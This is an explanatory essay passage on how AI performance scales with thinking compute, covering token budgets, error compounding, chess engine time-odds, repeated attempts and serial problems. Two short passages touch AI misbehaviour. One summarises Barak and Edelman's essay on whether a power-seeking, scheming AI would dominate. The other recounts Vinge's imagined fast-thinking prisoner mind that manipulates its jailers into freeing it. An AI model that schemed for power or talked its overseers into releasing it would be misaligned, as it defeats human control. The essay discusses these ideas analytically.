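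AISI's experiments show that some recent models can benefit from very large token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. The last column of the table gives the models' average gains in points per tenfold increase in tokens, to make the benchmarks easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
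|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points | about 0.1 |

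The TerminalBench figure is rough because the budget rose by less than half. The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain, since McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of its problems and the gains varied widely between models. On those problems, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while most later models were still improving at large budgets.

AISI's scoring of these runs favours longer thinking. A model could submit up to 999 answers to a task, and AISI counted the task as solved once one was right, so the curves can't fall even if the model later abandons right answers. In half of the runs, AISI also told the model whether each answer was correct, which someone with a new question could not do. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

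Larger token budgets made the most difference on long cybersecurity tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a 20-fold increase in the budget, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, lengthened the best models' time horizon at 80 percent success about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the horizon's growth over the past year was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. The measured pace of progress therefore depends partly on how much thinking the evaluators allow.

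Some of this gain comes from giving models enough tokens to finish a task. AISI found that tasks that would take a skilled person longer also require more tokens. One of its tests, a simulated attack on a computer network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through such a task may already have the ability to complete it, which a higher limit would reveal.

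These results fit Tillman's account but don't prove it. A model that makes good use of 50 million tokens might be extrapolating far beyond its training, or its developer might have trained it on much longer tasks. As Tillman recognises, outsiders can't easily tell which. Developers rarely publish how long their models think in training. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because a developer whose models extrapolate well can improve their results without paying for longer training runs.

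Tillman expects ceilings to be highest on tasks where a model can recognise small steps forward, such as mathematics and cybersecurity. Extra compute lets a model try another approach, but this helps only if the model can tell whether the new attempt is better. A programmer who can run a test after each change can keep what works and undo what doesn't, so even slow progress accumulates. Without a test, a model may replace a good draft with a worse one. This would explain why the same models improved on FrontierMath but hardly at all on HealthBench. If models become better at judging quality in other fields, longer thinking should start to help there too.

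### What longer thinking costs

A developer pays for training once, but inference costs money every time the model answers. If training a model costs $1 billion and it gives 100 billion answers, training adds 1 cent to the cost of each. If each answer needs $1 worth of thinking, the thinking costs $100 billion in total. Toby Ord is therefore concerned that much of the recent progress has come from spending more on each task. Progress of that kind would slow once the extra thinking cost more than it was worth.

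Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that costs per task can rise because models do larger tasks or because they spend more on tasks of the same size. Suppose a professional charges $100 an hour, and last year's model did one-hour tasks for $5. If this year's model does ten-hour tasks for $50, it spends ten times as much per task but still costs 5 percent of what the professional would charge. If it instead spent $50 on a one-hour task, it would cost half as much as the professional, and another doubling would eliminate the saving. Ord's concern applies fully only to the second kind of increase. AISI's finding that longer tasks need more tokens suggests that at least part of the rise comes from larger tasks, although it doesn't show how much.

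Epoch AI agrees with Ord that when a model can already solve a task with enough thinking, more thinking often seems to improve its results more efficiently than more reinforcement learning does. But it points out that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, so an expensive result may not stay expensive for long.

How quickly the cost of a given score falls depends on the benchmark and the method of measurement. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science questions, the cost of scoring 75 percent fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. Epoch AI had earlier found rates between 9-fold and 900-fold a year for different scores on six benchmarks. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues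 (2025) estimated a slower fall, of about 5- to 10-fold a year.

With logarithmic returns, even such fast price falls lead only to steady progress. Suppose that each tenfold increase in thinking adds 10 points to a score. On a fixed budget, a 13-fold annual fall in price then adds about 11 points a year, because the base-10 logarithm of 13 is 1.11. A fivefold fall adds about 7. To gain 20 points a year, a buyer would have to multiply their spending by about eight every year, even with the 13-fold fall.

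This calculation assumes that newer models do the same things as older ones for less money. METR warns that newer models often reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any price. McFadyen and colleagues likewise found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, while their reductions in token use were uneven. In such cases a fixed budget buys more than calculated, but it buys less when a model's curve has already levelled off. If GPT-5.4 Pro's extra-high setting became ten times cheaper, its users would save money but have little reason to expect better answers on GIM from spending the savings on even more thinking.

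## Can a small gain in ability produce a large gain in results?

Ten times the compute may add only a few points to a test score, but a shrinking gain on one measure can be a growing gain on another. This is true of long tasks in which every step has to go right, and of outcomes that depend on passing a threshold or beating a rival. It is less clear how far this holds elsewhere, and the evidence from successful people is mixed.

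### How accuracy compounds over a long task

Suppose a single mistake ruins a task, and a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened on the other steps. Its chance of completing n steps is p^n. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives the number of steps the model completes half of the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Gain over the row above | Steps completed with 50% probability |
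|---|---|---|
| 90% | | about 7 |
| 99% | 9 points | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 points | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 points | 6,931 |

With each row, accuracy rises by a tenth as many points as in the row before, but the manageable task becomes ten times as long. When p is close to 1, n is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. The same arithmetic applies on a smaller scale to short answers with all-or-nothing scoring.

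Returns to compute may still diminish under the formula, even though returns to accuracy do not. If the error rate per step fell with compute as slowly as the reducible error does in the original 2022 scaling law, ten times the compute would increase the length of task a model can manage by only 43 percent. Under the formula, METR's time horizon can double at regular intervals only if errors per step halve at the same intervals, which takes exponentially growing compute, better methods or both. Returns to compute could still be large if a task's value rises faster than its length; for example, a finished program may be worth far more than two half-finished ones.

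### Adding numbers for hundreds of steps

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derived this formula and then tested models on a long task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model was given a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

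The researchers first tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without a chain of thought. All but the smallest got the first total right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model's chance of having got every total right fell below 50 percent. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones that had done equally well on the first, so a single-turn test would have missed most of the difference between them.

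In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and let them think before answering. They looked for the longest list that each model could add up with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. The formula gives an accuracy per step of about 99.99 percent for GPT-5 and about 99.81 percent for Gemini. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points would explain an 18-fold difference in length. These accuracies are rough estimates, because a model can add numbers in groups instead of one at a time.

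The experiments also showed where the formula goes wrong. Accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on, even though the turns did not get harder. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues gave models transcripts altered to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors a transcript contained, the worse the model did on turn 100. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of mistakes. Larger models still showed the effect, but the reasoning models they tested did not.

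### Errors are not independent

When errors cluster in a few attempts, more attempts succeed, but improving accuracy helps less. Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must be correct, and accuracy averages 99 percent per step. If errors are independent, 37 percent of attempts succeed, and halving the error rate raises that to 61 percent. If instead one attempt in ten contains ten errors and the rest contain none, 90 percent succeed, and halving the error rate by halving the number of bad attempts raises that to 95 percent.

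Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found signs of such dependence on eight repetitive tasks, including arithmetic and reversing lists. A formula that assumed independent errors fitted the results of three reasoning models poorly. A formula that assumed small internal errors accumulate until they push the model to a wrong token fitted better. Under this second formula, accuracy stays near 100 percent on short tasks and then falls as a power of task length, which is eventually slower than the exponential fall in p^n.

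Lengthening a task can also make its early steps harder. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave the open model Qwen3-8B a chain of small calculations in versions of 24 and 48 steps, with the same first 24 steps in both. The model got those steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version, but in only 573 of 800 at the long one. Based on the short version, the formula predicts that about 76 percent of attempts would complete all 48 steps, but fewer than a quarter did. Much of the drop in accuracy came from the longer lists of numbers in the question. A second model showed the same weakness, so improving accuracy on short tasks may not increase the length of task a model can manage as much as the formula predicts.

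A model that fixes its own errors can handle longer tasks. If it fixes half of them, only half as many do lasting harm, and it can handle tasks twice as long. If it fixes 90 percent, it can handle tasks ten times as long. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors that AI agents made while using websites and desktop programs. The agents repaired 725 of them without help, usually within two or three steps. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 46 percent of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 66 percent. If both models made errors equally often, that difference alone would let the newer model handle tasks 1.6 times as long.

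Agents completed 60 percent of tasks when they repaired every error, 21 percent when they repaired none, and 18 percent when they repaired only some. One unrepaired error seems to do about as much harm as several, as the formula assumes. Easier tasks may have errors that are easier to repair, so the figures don't show how much the repairs helped. Reasoning seems to make repair more common. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that on tasks that benefit from step-by-step work, reasoning models recovered from failures two to three times as often as ordinary ones.

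A developer can also add error correction from outside, as Meyerson and colleagues did for the million-move Tower of Hanoi. Their system keeps asking for the same move until one answer is k votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree, the chance of choosing the wrong answer is

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

With p = 0.99 and a lead of four votes, the chance of error at each step is about one in 100 million. A task of a million steps would then succeed about 99 percent of the time, with only four or five queries per step instead of one. This depends on someone dividing the task into small steps beforehand and on the votes not sharing the same mistake, and much real work meets neither condition.

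### Do agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding argument to METR's tasks, measuring their length in the minutes a person would need instead of in steps. If an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each of those minutes, its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its 50 percent time horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks.

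Under this model, the 80 percent horizon should be 32 percent as long as the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth as long. METR estimated the first ratio at 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is within the margin of error. Ord took the model's fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many parts, all of which must succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would imply, perhaps because they recover better.

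Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after a reanalysis of METR's data with a more flexible curve:

chance of success = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here t is the task's length in human time and λ sets the overall scale. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. k has little effect near the 50 percent horizon but a large effect far from it. The table is for an agent with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours.

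| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 40-hour tasks | 6% | 20% |
| Length of task completed 99% of the time | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

METR's curve fits the data slightly better than either, and implies a 99 percent horizon about 20 times as long as the falling-hazard curve does. Ord therefore considers horizons at that level of reliability very uncertain.

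Zhao showed that such curves cannot establish whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of failing in each hour of some tasks and a 10 percent chance in each hour of others. If the two kinds are equally common, it completes 70 percent of one-hour tasks and 36 percent of four-hour tasks. With a constant 30 percent chance of failure per hour, it would complete only 24 percent of the four-hour tasks. The chance of failure therefore seems to fall over time, although it is constant within every task, because most of the successes on longer tasks come from the easier kind. Ord had mentioned this possibility in 2025. Evaluators would have to record where in a task each agent goes wrong to determine whether its chance of failure really falls.

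### Thresholds and contests

Many results are useful only above some threshold of quality. A bridge that can almost hold its load, for example, is useless. In such cases, a small gain in quality can turn a worthless result into a valuable one.

Current agents often get through much of a task without completing it. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 long computing tasks. On the 30 tasks that involved reproducing the behaviour of a scientific or engineering program, the models averaged 65 percent with partial credit, but only 22 percent when only full success counted. Over all the tasks, GPT-6 Astra's average score was 3 percent higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.69 against 0.67), but Astra finished or nearly finished 16 percent more tasks (37 against 32).

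The part of a task that a model can't yet do may also be the hardest part. No model solved 24 of the 77 tasks, half of which required diagnosing and repairing a faulty analysis. On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of office-style computer tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 percent of tasks lasting under 45 minutes, while no model completed more than 10 percent of those lasting well over two hours. Once a result has passed its threshold, further improvement may add nothing. For example, a bridge that can carry ten times its heaviest load is no more useful than one that can carry five times that load.

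Contests can magnify small differences much further. Suppose one side has a 55 percent chance of winning each round, and whoever wins more rounds takes the whole prize. The stronger side wins 63 percent of contests with 11 rounds, 84 percent with 101 rounds and 99.9 percent with 1,001. In business, a company that is consistently a little better at pricing or design could take most of a market this way. But a slight edge hardly matters if one large stroke of luck decides the contest.

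Winning a contest may do little for anyone else. If two companies are racing to develop the same drug and one finishes a week earlier, it may get the entire patent, but patients get the drug only a week sooner. An advantage over rivals also disappears once they obtain the same AI system. Contests are therefore better evidence about who gains power or money from better AI than about whether overall progress speeds up.

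### Ability and success among people

If small differences in ability have large effects, those effects should be visible in people's careers. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in 1971, has followed children who scored exceptionally well on a university entrance test by about age 13. Even within the top 1 percent, those who had scored highest were more likely, decades later, to have earned doctorates, published scientific work and obtained patents. In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008), Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow compared participants with the same level of degree. The higher scorers still produced more patents and publications, so better qualifications can't be the whole explanation.

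Among the highest earners in Sweden, greater ability does not seem to bring higher pay. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) examines men who had taken a compulsory test for military service. Its abstract, quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2023), reports a strong overall relationship between ability and pay among 59,000 men. Above €60,000 a year, however, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, a level that about a sixth of people exceed. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige among prestigious occupations such as doctor, judge and professor were also unrelated to ability.

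The two findings are compatible because the American study measures how achievement varies with ability, while the Swedish one measures how ability varies with income. If 100 of 10,000 people were exceptionally able, and 10 percent of them and 1 percent of the others became top earners, there would be 10 exceptionally able top earners and 99 others. Exceptionally able people would be ten times as likely to become top earners, but most top earners would not be exceptionally able. The studies also measure different achievements. Patents and scientific papers depend more directly on solving hard problems than high salaries do, since salaries also reflect family background, choice of industry and luck.

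*AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, a 2022 essay by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, argues that cognitive ability has diminishing returns in long-term strategy within the human range. Chief executives make decisions with very large consequences, yet their cognitive ability is only about one standard deviation above average. If much better information processing gave a large advantage in this work, Barak and Edelman expect that people with far more of it would dominate such positions. If they are right, an AI system that schemed for power would be one more ambitious actor among many, unless it was also much better at long-term planning.

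Critics answered that cognitive ability improves performance in most complicated jobs, and that very few people have extreme ability. Companies also choose leaders for other qualities, such as experience and the ability to persuade. Evidence that leaders are only moderately clever therefore mainly shows how people become leaders. Measuring how much ability improves leaders' results would require comparing more and less able leaders in similar companies.

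### Why the human range is a poor guide

Ability can be weakly correlated with results among people and still have a huge effect outside the human range. This matters because an AI system might differ from all people much more than they differ from one another. Suppose managers' results are the sum of ability and luck, and the standard deviation of luck is three times that of ability. Ability then explains only 10 percent of the variation in results. But a newcomer whose ability was 12 standard deviations above average would, with average luck, outperform more than 99.9 percent of managers.

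This evidence is equally compatible with almost no effect. If the benefit of ability stopped growing at four standard deviations above average, data on ordinary managers would look almost the same, but the newcomer would have only a modest advantage. The study of precocious children can't exclude this either, because its participants are still within the human range. IQ doesn't help us extend the curve, because psychologists define it by comparing people with one another, so an IQ of 1,000 has no agreed meaning.

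Defenders of Barak and Edelman's argument see no reason to expect a sudden change beyond the human range. They point out that the decisive step in the theory of computation is universality, because a universal machine can carry out any computation, however simple its parts. But this holds only if the machine has enough time and memory, and two universal machines can differ enormously in what they finish before a deadline.

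## Is a faster thinker a better one?

Speed alone lets a mind take more steps before a deadline. A chess player who thinks twice as fast can examine twice as many moves before her clock runs out, but she brings the same knowledge and judgment to them. Whether this helps depends on whether she is capable of the steps she needs. In chess and similar games, researchers can vary thinking time while keeping everything else the same. Extra time reliably improves play, but the gains shrink as play gets stronger, and a weak player may need hundreds of times as long to match a strong one.

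### Vinge's dog

Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through "a thousand years of doggy living", would gain any human insight. He evidently thought not, unless someone also rewired it. But in the same passage he argued that speed would make a mind of human quality very powerful. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times as fast as the jailers, and so fits a year of thought into about 32 seconds of their time. He argued that the prisoner could, within a few years of its own time, devise advice that would lead the jailers to set it free.

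In a similar example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a copy of a human brain runs a million times as fast and does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Even a thousandfold speedup would fit a thousand years of thought into one year. That seems enough for centuries of progress in a theoretical subject, where nobody has to wait for experiments.

The two intuitions differ over whether the thinker can reach the necessary ideas. Suppose a proof needs five ideas in sequence, and a mathematician has a 1 in 100 chance each day of finding the next one. She needs 500 days on average, or half a day if she thinks a thousand times faster. Many problems in physics are like this for a good physicist. Now suppose one of the ideas is so foreign to her way of thinking that her daily chance of finding it is 1 in 10 billion. She needs 27 million years on average, and a thousandfold speedup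 still leaves 27,000 years. If she could never have the idea, as is presumably true of a dog and calculus, speed makes no difference.

The difficult cases lie in between, because people can extend their reach by inventing notation, writing down results and teaching each other methods. An idea that was out of reach in one century can be routine in the next. Fermat's Last Theorem took 357 years to prove, from 1637 to 1994. A mathematician of 1637 who thought a thousand times as fast could have done 357 years of thinking in about four months. But she would have had to invent, alone, several branches of mathematics that many people with different interests developed together. Nobody knows whether one mind could do this, as the optimistic intuition requires, or would spend most of the time returning to the same ideas.

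### What chess programs gain from more time

A chess program, or engine, works by examining possible sequences of moves, so giving it twice as much time has the same effect as running it on a processor twice as fast. Players and engines have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts the results of their games. A player rated 100 points higher should score 64 percent, counting a draw as half a win, and one rated 400 points higher should score 91 percent.

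The *time odds matches* tests (2021) matched 11 engines against copies of themselves that had twice as long to think. The table shows how many rating points five of them gained from each doubling.

| Engine | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds a move | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3,700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
| Dragon 2.5 | 3,650 | 52 | 43 | 35 | 24 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3,500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
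| Clover 2.4 | 3,200 | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2,700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |

Sixteen times as much thinking added about 470 points to the rating of the chess engine Fruit but only about 110 to Stockfish 14's. For most of the engines, each doubling of thinking tended to add less than the one before. In an earlier test of one engine, Komodo 9.3, the first doubling added 144 points and the eighth and last added 51, according to *Doubling of time control*, a thread on the chess forum TalkChess.

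A neural network's gains from more search shrink too. Braun (2026, *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*) trained a small network for two and a half days by having it play against itself. The network then played with different limits on the number of searches, each of which explores one more line of play.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
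| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Without search, the network plays the move it ranks first, at the level of an ordinary club player. With 100,000 searches, which take less than five seconds, it is probably stronger than any human, although its rating comes from matches against Stockfish and isn't strictly comparable with human ratings. At the two largest budgets, the search explored several lines at once, which can make it slightly less efficient and may explain part of the fall in the last two gains.

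Some of the shrinkage also comes from chess itself, because perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw. When one copy of Stockfish 14 had 8 seconds a move and the other had 16, they already drew 89 percent of their games. One contributor to the TalkChess thread objected that the engine still finds better moves with more time, but that its rating hardly shows this because so many games end in draws. Another, Kai Laskos, withdrew his earlier general statements about the gain per doubling, because the figure depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating formula treats draws.

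The relation looks much steadier over the whole history of computer chess. Neil Thompson and colleagues, whose survey Thorstad draws on, found in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) that between 1957 and 2019, a tenfold increase in computing power went with 242 more rating points, or about 73 per doubling. But programmers also improved their engines over the same period, so this figure combines the effects of more computation and better programs. The matches between copies of one engine are a cleaner test of speed.

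### Exchanging speed for quality

The engine tests also allow a rough estimate of how much extra time a weaker engine needs to match a stronger one. Stockfish 14 is about 1,000 points stronger than Fruit 2.1. If Fruit kept gaining about 118 points per doubling of time, its average in the table, it would need about 350 times as much time to catch up, or nearly six minutes for every second that Stockfish uses. The real figure is probably higher, because gains usually shrink as time increases and matches between copies of the same engine tend to exaggerate differences in strength.

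The extra time a weaker engine needs to match a stronger one can grow as both get more time. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish project's wiki, compares Stockfish 14 with the newer Stockfish 17. When Stockfish 17 had ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, Stockfish 14 needed about 6 times as long to play equally well. When Stockfish 17 had a minute plus 0.6 seconds per move, Stockfish 14 needed about 16 times as long. (The second figure appears to be an extrapolation, since the published results stop at 8 times, where Stockfish 17 was still ahead.) Measuring the gap in time avoids any dependence on how ratings treat draws. The better engine gains more from extra time, so speed and quality reinforce each other here.

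In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured a similar trade-off between training and thinking in Hex, a game in which two players place pieces on a board of six-sided cells and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, using the same self-play method as Braun. On the largest board, a network with a tenth of the training compute could match a better-trained one by using about 15 times as much test-time compute for search, and a network with a hundredth could do so by using about 225 times as much.

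The exchange between training and search held only within limits. Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions, which covers a little over two such steps. Each network's strength also followed an S-shaped curve as its search grew, so the gains eventually flattened. Jones had expected thinking to need much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

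Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 rating points on every board size. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar results for the games Connect Four and Pentago. These returns again look large or small depending on the scale. Ratings grow with the logarithm of compute, but 500 points multiply the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 18, so the odds grow faster than compute does.

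Jones points out that a simple lottery would behave nearly the same way. Suppose each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's compute then wins two-thirds of the games, which is roughly what he found in Hex. If real thinking works like this, a faster thinker considers more ideas from the same pool and keeps the best.

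Games suit a fast thinker better than most problems do, because the rules are fully known and the number of positions is finite. Even a program with no understanding would eventually find the best move by trying everything. But chess has roughly 10^44 possible positions, and a machine examining a billion billion per second would need about 3 billion billion years to check them all. A dog's mind faced with calculus may be even worse off, because it has no list of possible steps to work through.

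### Grandmasters with less time

Human masters seem to depend less on thinking time than engines do. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found in the 1940s that world-class players noticed promising moves much earlier than weaker experts did, without examining many more moves. He remarked that Max Euwe, a former world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes, which is 180 times as long.

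Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon looked for the same effect in Garry Kasparov's games. While world champion, Kasparov played matches against four to eight members of a national team at once, which left him far less time per move than in a tournament. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996) reports that he played only slightly below his usual strength. With four more matches included, his median performance was 2,682, while his tournament rating in those years was mostly between 2,700 and 2,800. Fruit, a chess engine with a similar rating on a separate scale, would lose about 300 points if its time were cut sixfold. Gobet and Simon concluded that a master relies mostly on recognising familiar patterns and much less on calculating ahead.

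Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst disputed this in 2003, using games that leading grandmasters had played against each other at different speeds. The players made 5.02 serious errors per 1,000 moves in classical games, with about three minutes per move, and 6.85 in rapid games, with less than 30 seconds per move. Chabris and Hearst considered the difference substantial and took it as evidence that calculation matters.

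Gobet (2003) replied in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* that a sixfold cut in time had increased errors by only 36.5 percent. He argued that errors should have increased more if skill depended mainly on how many moves a player could examine. He also noted that a count of serious errors leaves out the small inaccuracies that decide many games between strong players, and that nobody had a comparable error rate for weaker players. Without one, we can't say how many rating points the extra errors are worth. But the figures do show that the returns to speed are far from proportional. They suggest that a grandmaster who thought six times as fast would make about 27 percent fewer serious errors in a rapid game.

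Two larger studies seem to disagree about whether speed changes who wins. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004) found that results in blitz chess, where each player has five minutes for the whole game, accounted for up to 81 percent of the variation in players' overall ratings. But *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007) found that differences in rating predicted results less well as games got faster, both on an internet chess server and in world championship matches. Both findings can be true if faster games narrow the gaps between players but leave their ranking mostly unchanged. In that case, stronger players benefit more from extra time, just as Stockfish 17 benefits more than Stockfish 14.

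### Why slow decisions are often worse

In these comparisons, the organisers set the speed of the game. When players choose how long to spend on each move, the pattern reverses. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, studied 80,359 moves from 1,592 professional games and used Stockfish to identify the best move in each position. For each extra minute a player spent on a move, the chance that it was the best one was about 2.3 percentage points lower.

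Players think longest about the positions they find hardest, so their slow moves can look worse even if thinking longer helps. Suppose a player finds the best move in an easy position 90 percent of the time after one minute and 95 percent after five. In a hard position, the figures are 20 and 40 percent. If she spends one minute on easy positions and five on hard ones, her quick moves are right 90 percent of the time and her slow moves only 40 percent.

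Sunde and colleagues tried to remove this effect by comparing moves by the same player in the same game, adjusting for the time left on the clock, the complexity of the position and how much better the best move was than the second best. The fall shrank to about 1.6 points per minute. They explain the remaining fall with a model in which a player gathers evidence about the possible moves and stops once it is strong enough. More evidence improves the choice, but players also stop early when they happen to see the answer quickly. An engine can estimate how complicated a position is, but not whether a particular grandmaster understood it immediately.

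Michael Schirner, Gustavo Deco and Petra Ritter found in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (2023) that people with higher intelligence test scores solved easy problems faster but took longer over hard ones. They also simulated 650 participants' brains. In the simulations, brain regions whose activity was less well synchronised reached decisions sooner, before they had combined all the evidence.

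Here too, the participants chose their own pace. Someone who has no idea how to solve a hard problem may guess and move on, while someone who sees a possible approach has a reason to keep working. So although the result shows that able people do not simply run the same mental process faster, it doesn't show that slowing someone down would make them more able. Measuring the effect of time itself requires an experiment that assigns thinking times at random, and the engine matches come closest to that.

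### Many attempts instead of one long one

Developers can also increase the amount of thinking without making any single line of thought faster or longer, by letting a model attempt the same problem many times. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt, 100 attempts give it a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and 1,000 make success almost certain. If its chance on each attempt is one in 100,000, 1,000 attempts give it only a 1 percent chance. Like speed, repeated attempts can make a rare success likely, but they don't help a model that can't succeed at all.

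In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an open model, a set of real software bugs to fix. It fixed 15.9 percent of them with one attempt at each and 56 percent with 250. At the time, the best published single-attempt result for any system was 43 percent, so a weaker model given many attempts did better than stronger models given one.

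A set of tests could confirm which repairs worked, but Brown and colleagues found that repeated attempts were much less useful on mathematics problems without such a check. With 10,000 attempts, at least one answer was right on more than 95 percent of the problems. But the usual ways of choosing among the answers, such as taking the most common one or asking another model to rate them, stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, so the system could not reliably pick out the right answer.

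Even a good test can set a low limit on what repeated attempts achieve. Suppose a model is right in 1 percent of its attempts, and a test accepts every right answer but also 1 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the test accepts 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so only about half of the accepted answers are right. More attempts do not change this proportion. If the model is right once in 1,000 attempts, about 9 percent of accepted answers are right. Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found this problem in real programming tests in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024). Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the standard tests but failed more thorough ones. In some cases, a weak model could not have matched a strong model's single-attempt accuracy with any number of attempts.

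### Steps that must follow one another

A search through chess moves divides fairly well among parallel processor threads. *Useful data* reports older tests in which Stockfish running on eight threads beat a single-threaded version by 179 rating points in one-minute games. A single thread with eight times as long to search beat the same opponent by 218 points. Eight threads thus achieved about 82 percent of the gain from eight times as much time. They fell short because they sometimes searched the same lines or lacked each other's latest results.

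Other problems can hardly be split into parts that can be worked on at the same time. In 1999 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest published a puzzle that requires squaring a number about 80 trillion times in a row, keeping the remainder after a division each time. Every step needs the result of the previous one, so a faster computer would finish sooner, but a thousand computers would be no faster than one. Rivest expected the puzzle to take 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years on an ordinary processor, while another team with specially designed hardware was on course to finish in about two months.

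Yuxi Liu and colleagues argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) that many important problems are inherently serial, meaning that they require a sequence of steps that each depend on earlier ones. Their examples include some kinds of mathematical reasoning, the simulation of physical systems, and planning in which each decision depends on the last. Without a chain of thought, a model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can take. A longer chain of thought adds steps, while wider layers only add arithmetic to each step. A hundred short attempts in parallel therefore cannot replace one long chain on an inherently serial problem, even with the same total compute.

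The argument assumes that some problems a computer can solve reasonably quickly step by step cannot be solved dramatically faster in parallel. When Liu and colleagues wrote, most computer scientists accepted this conjecture, but nobody had proved it. The argument also concerns how difficulty grows as a problem gets larger, so it doesn't settle how many steps any particular problem needs. Often a good approximation is enough. A weather forecaster, for example, doesn't need the path of every molecule.

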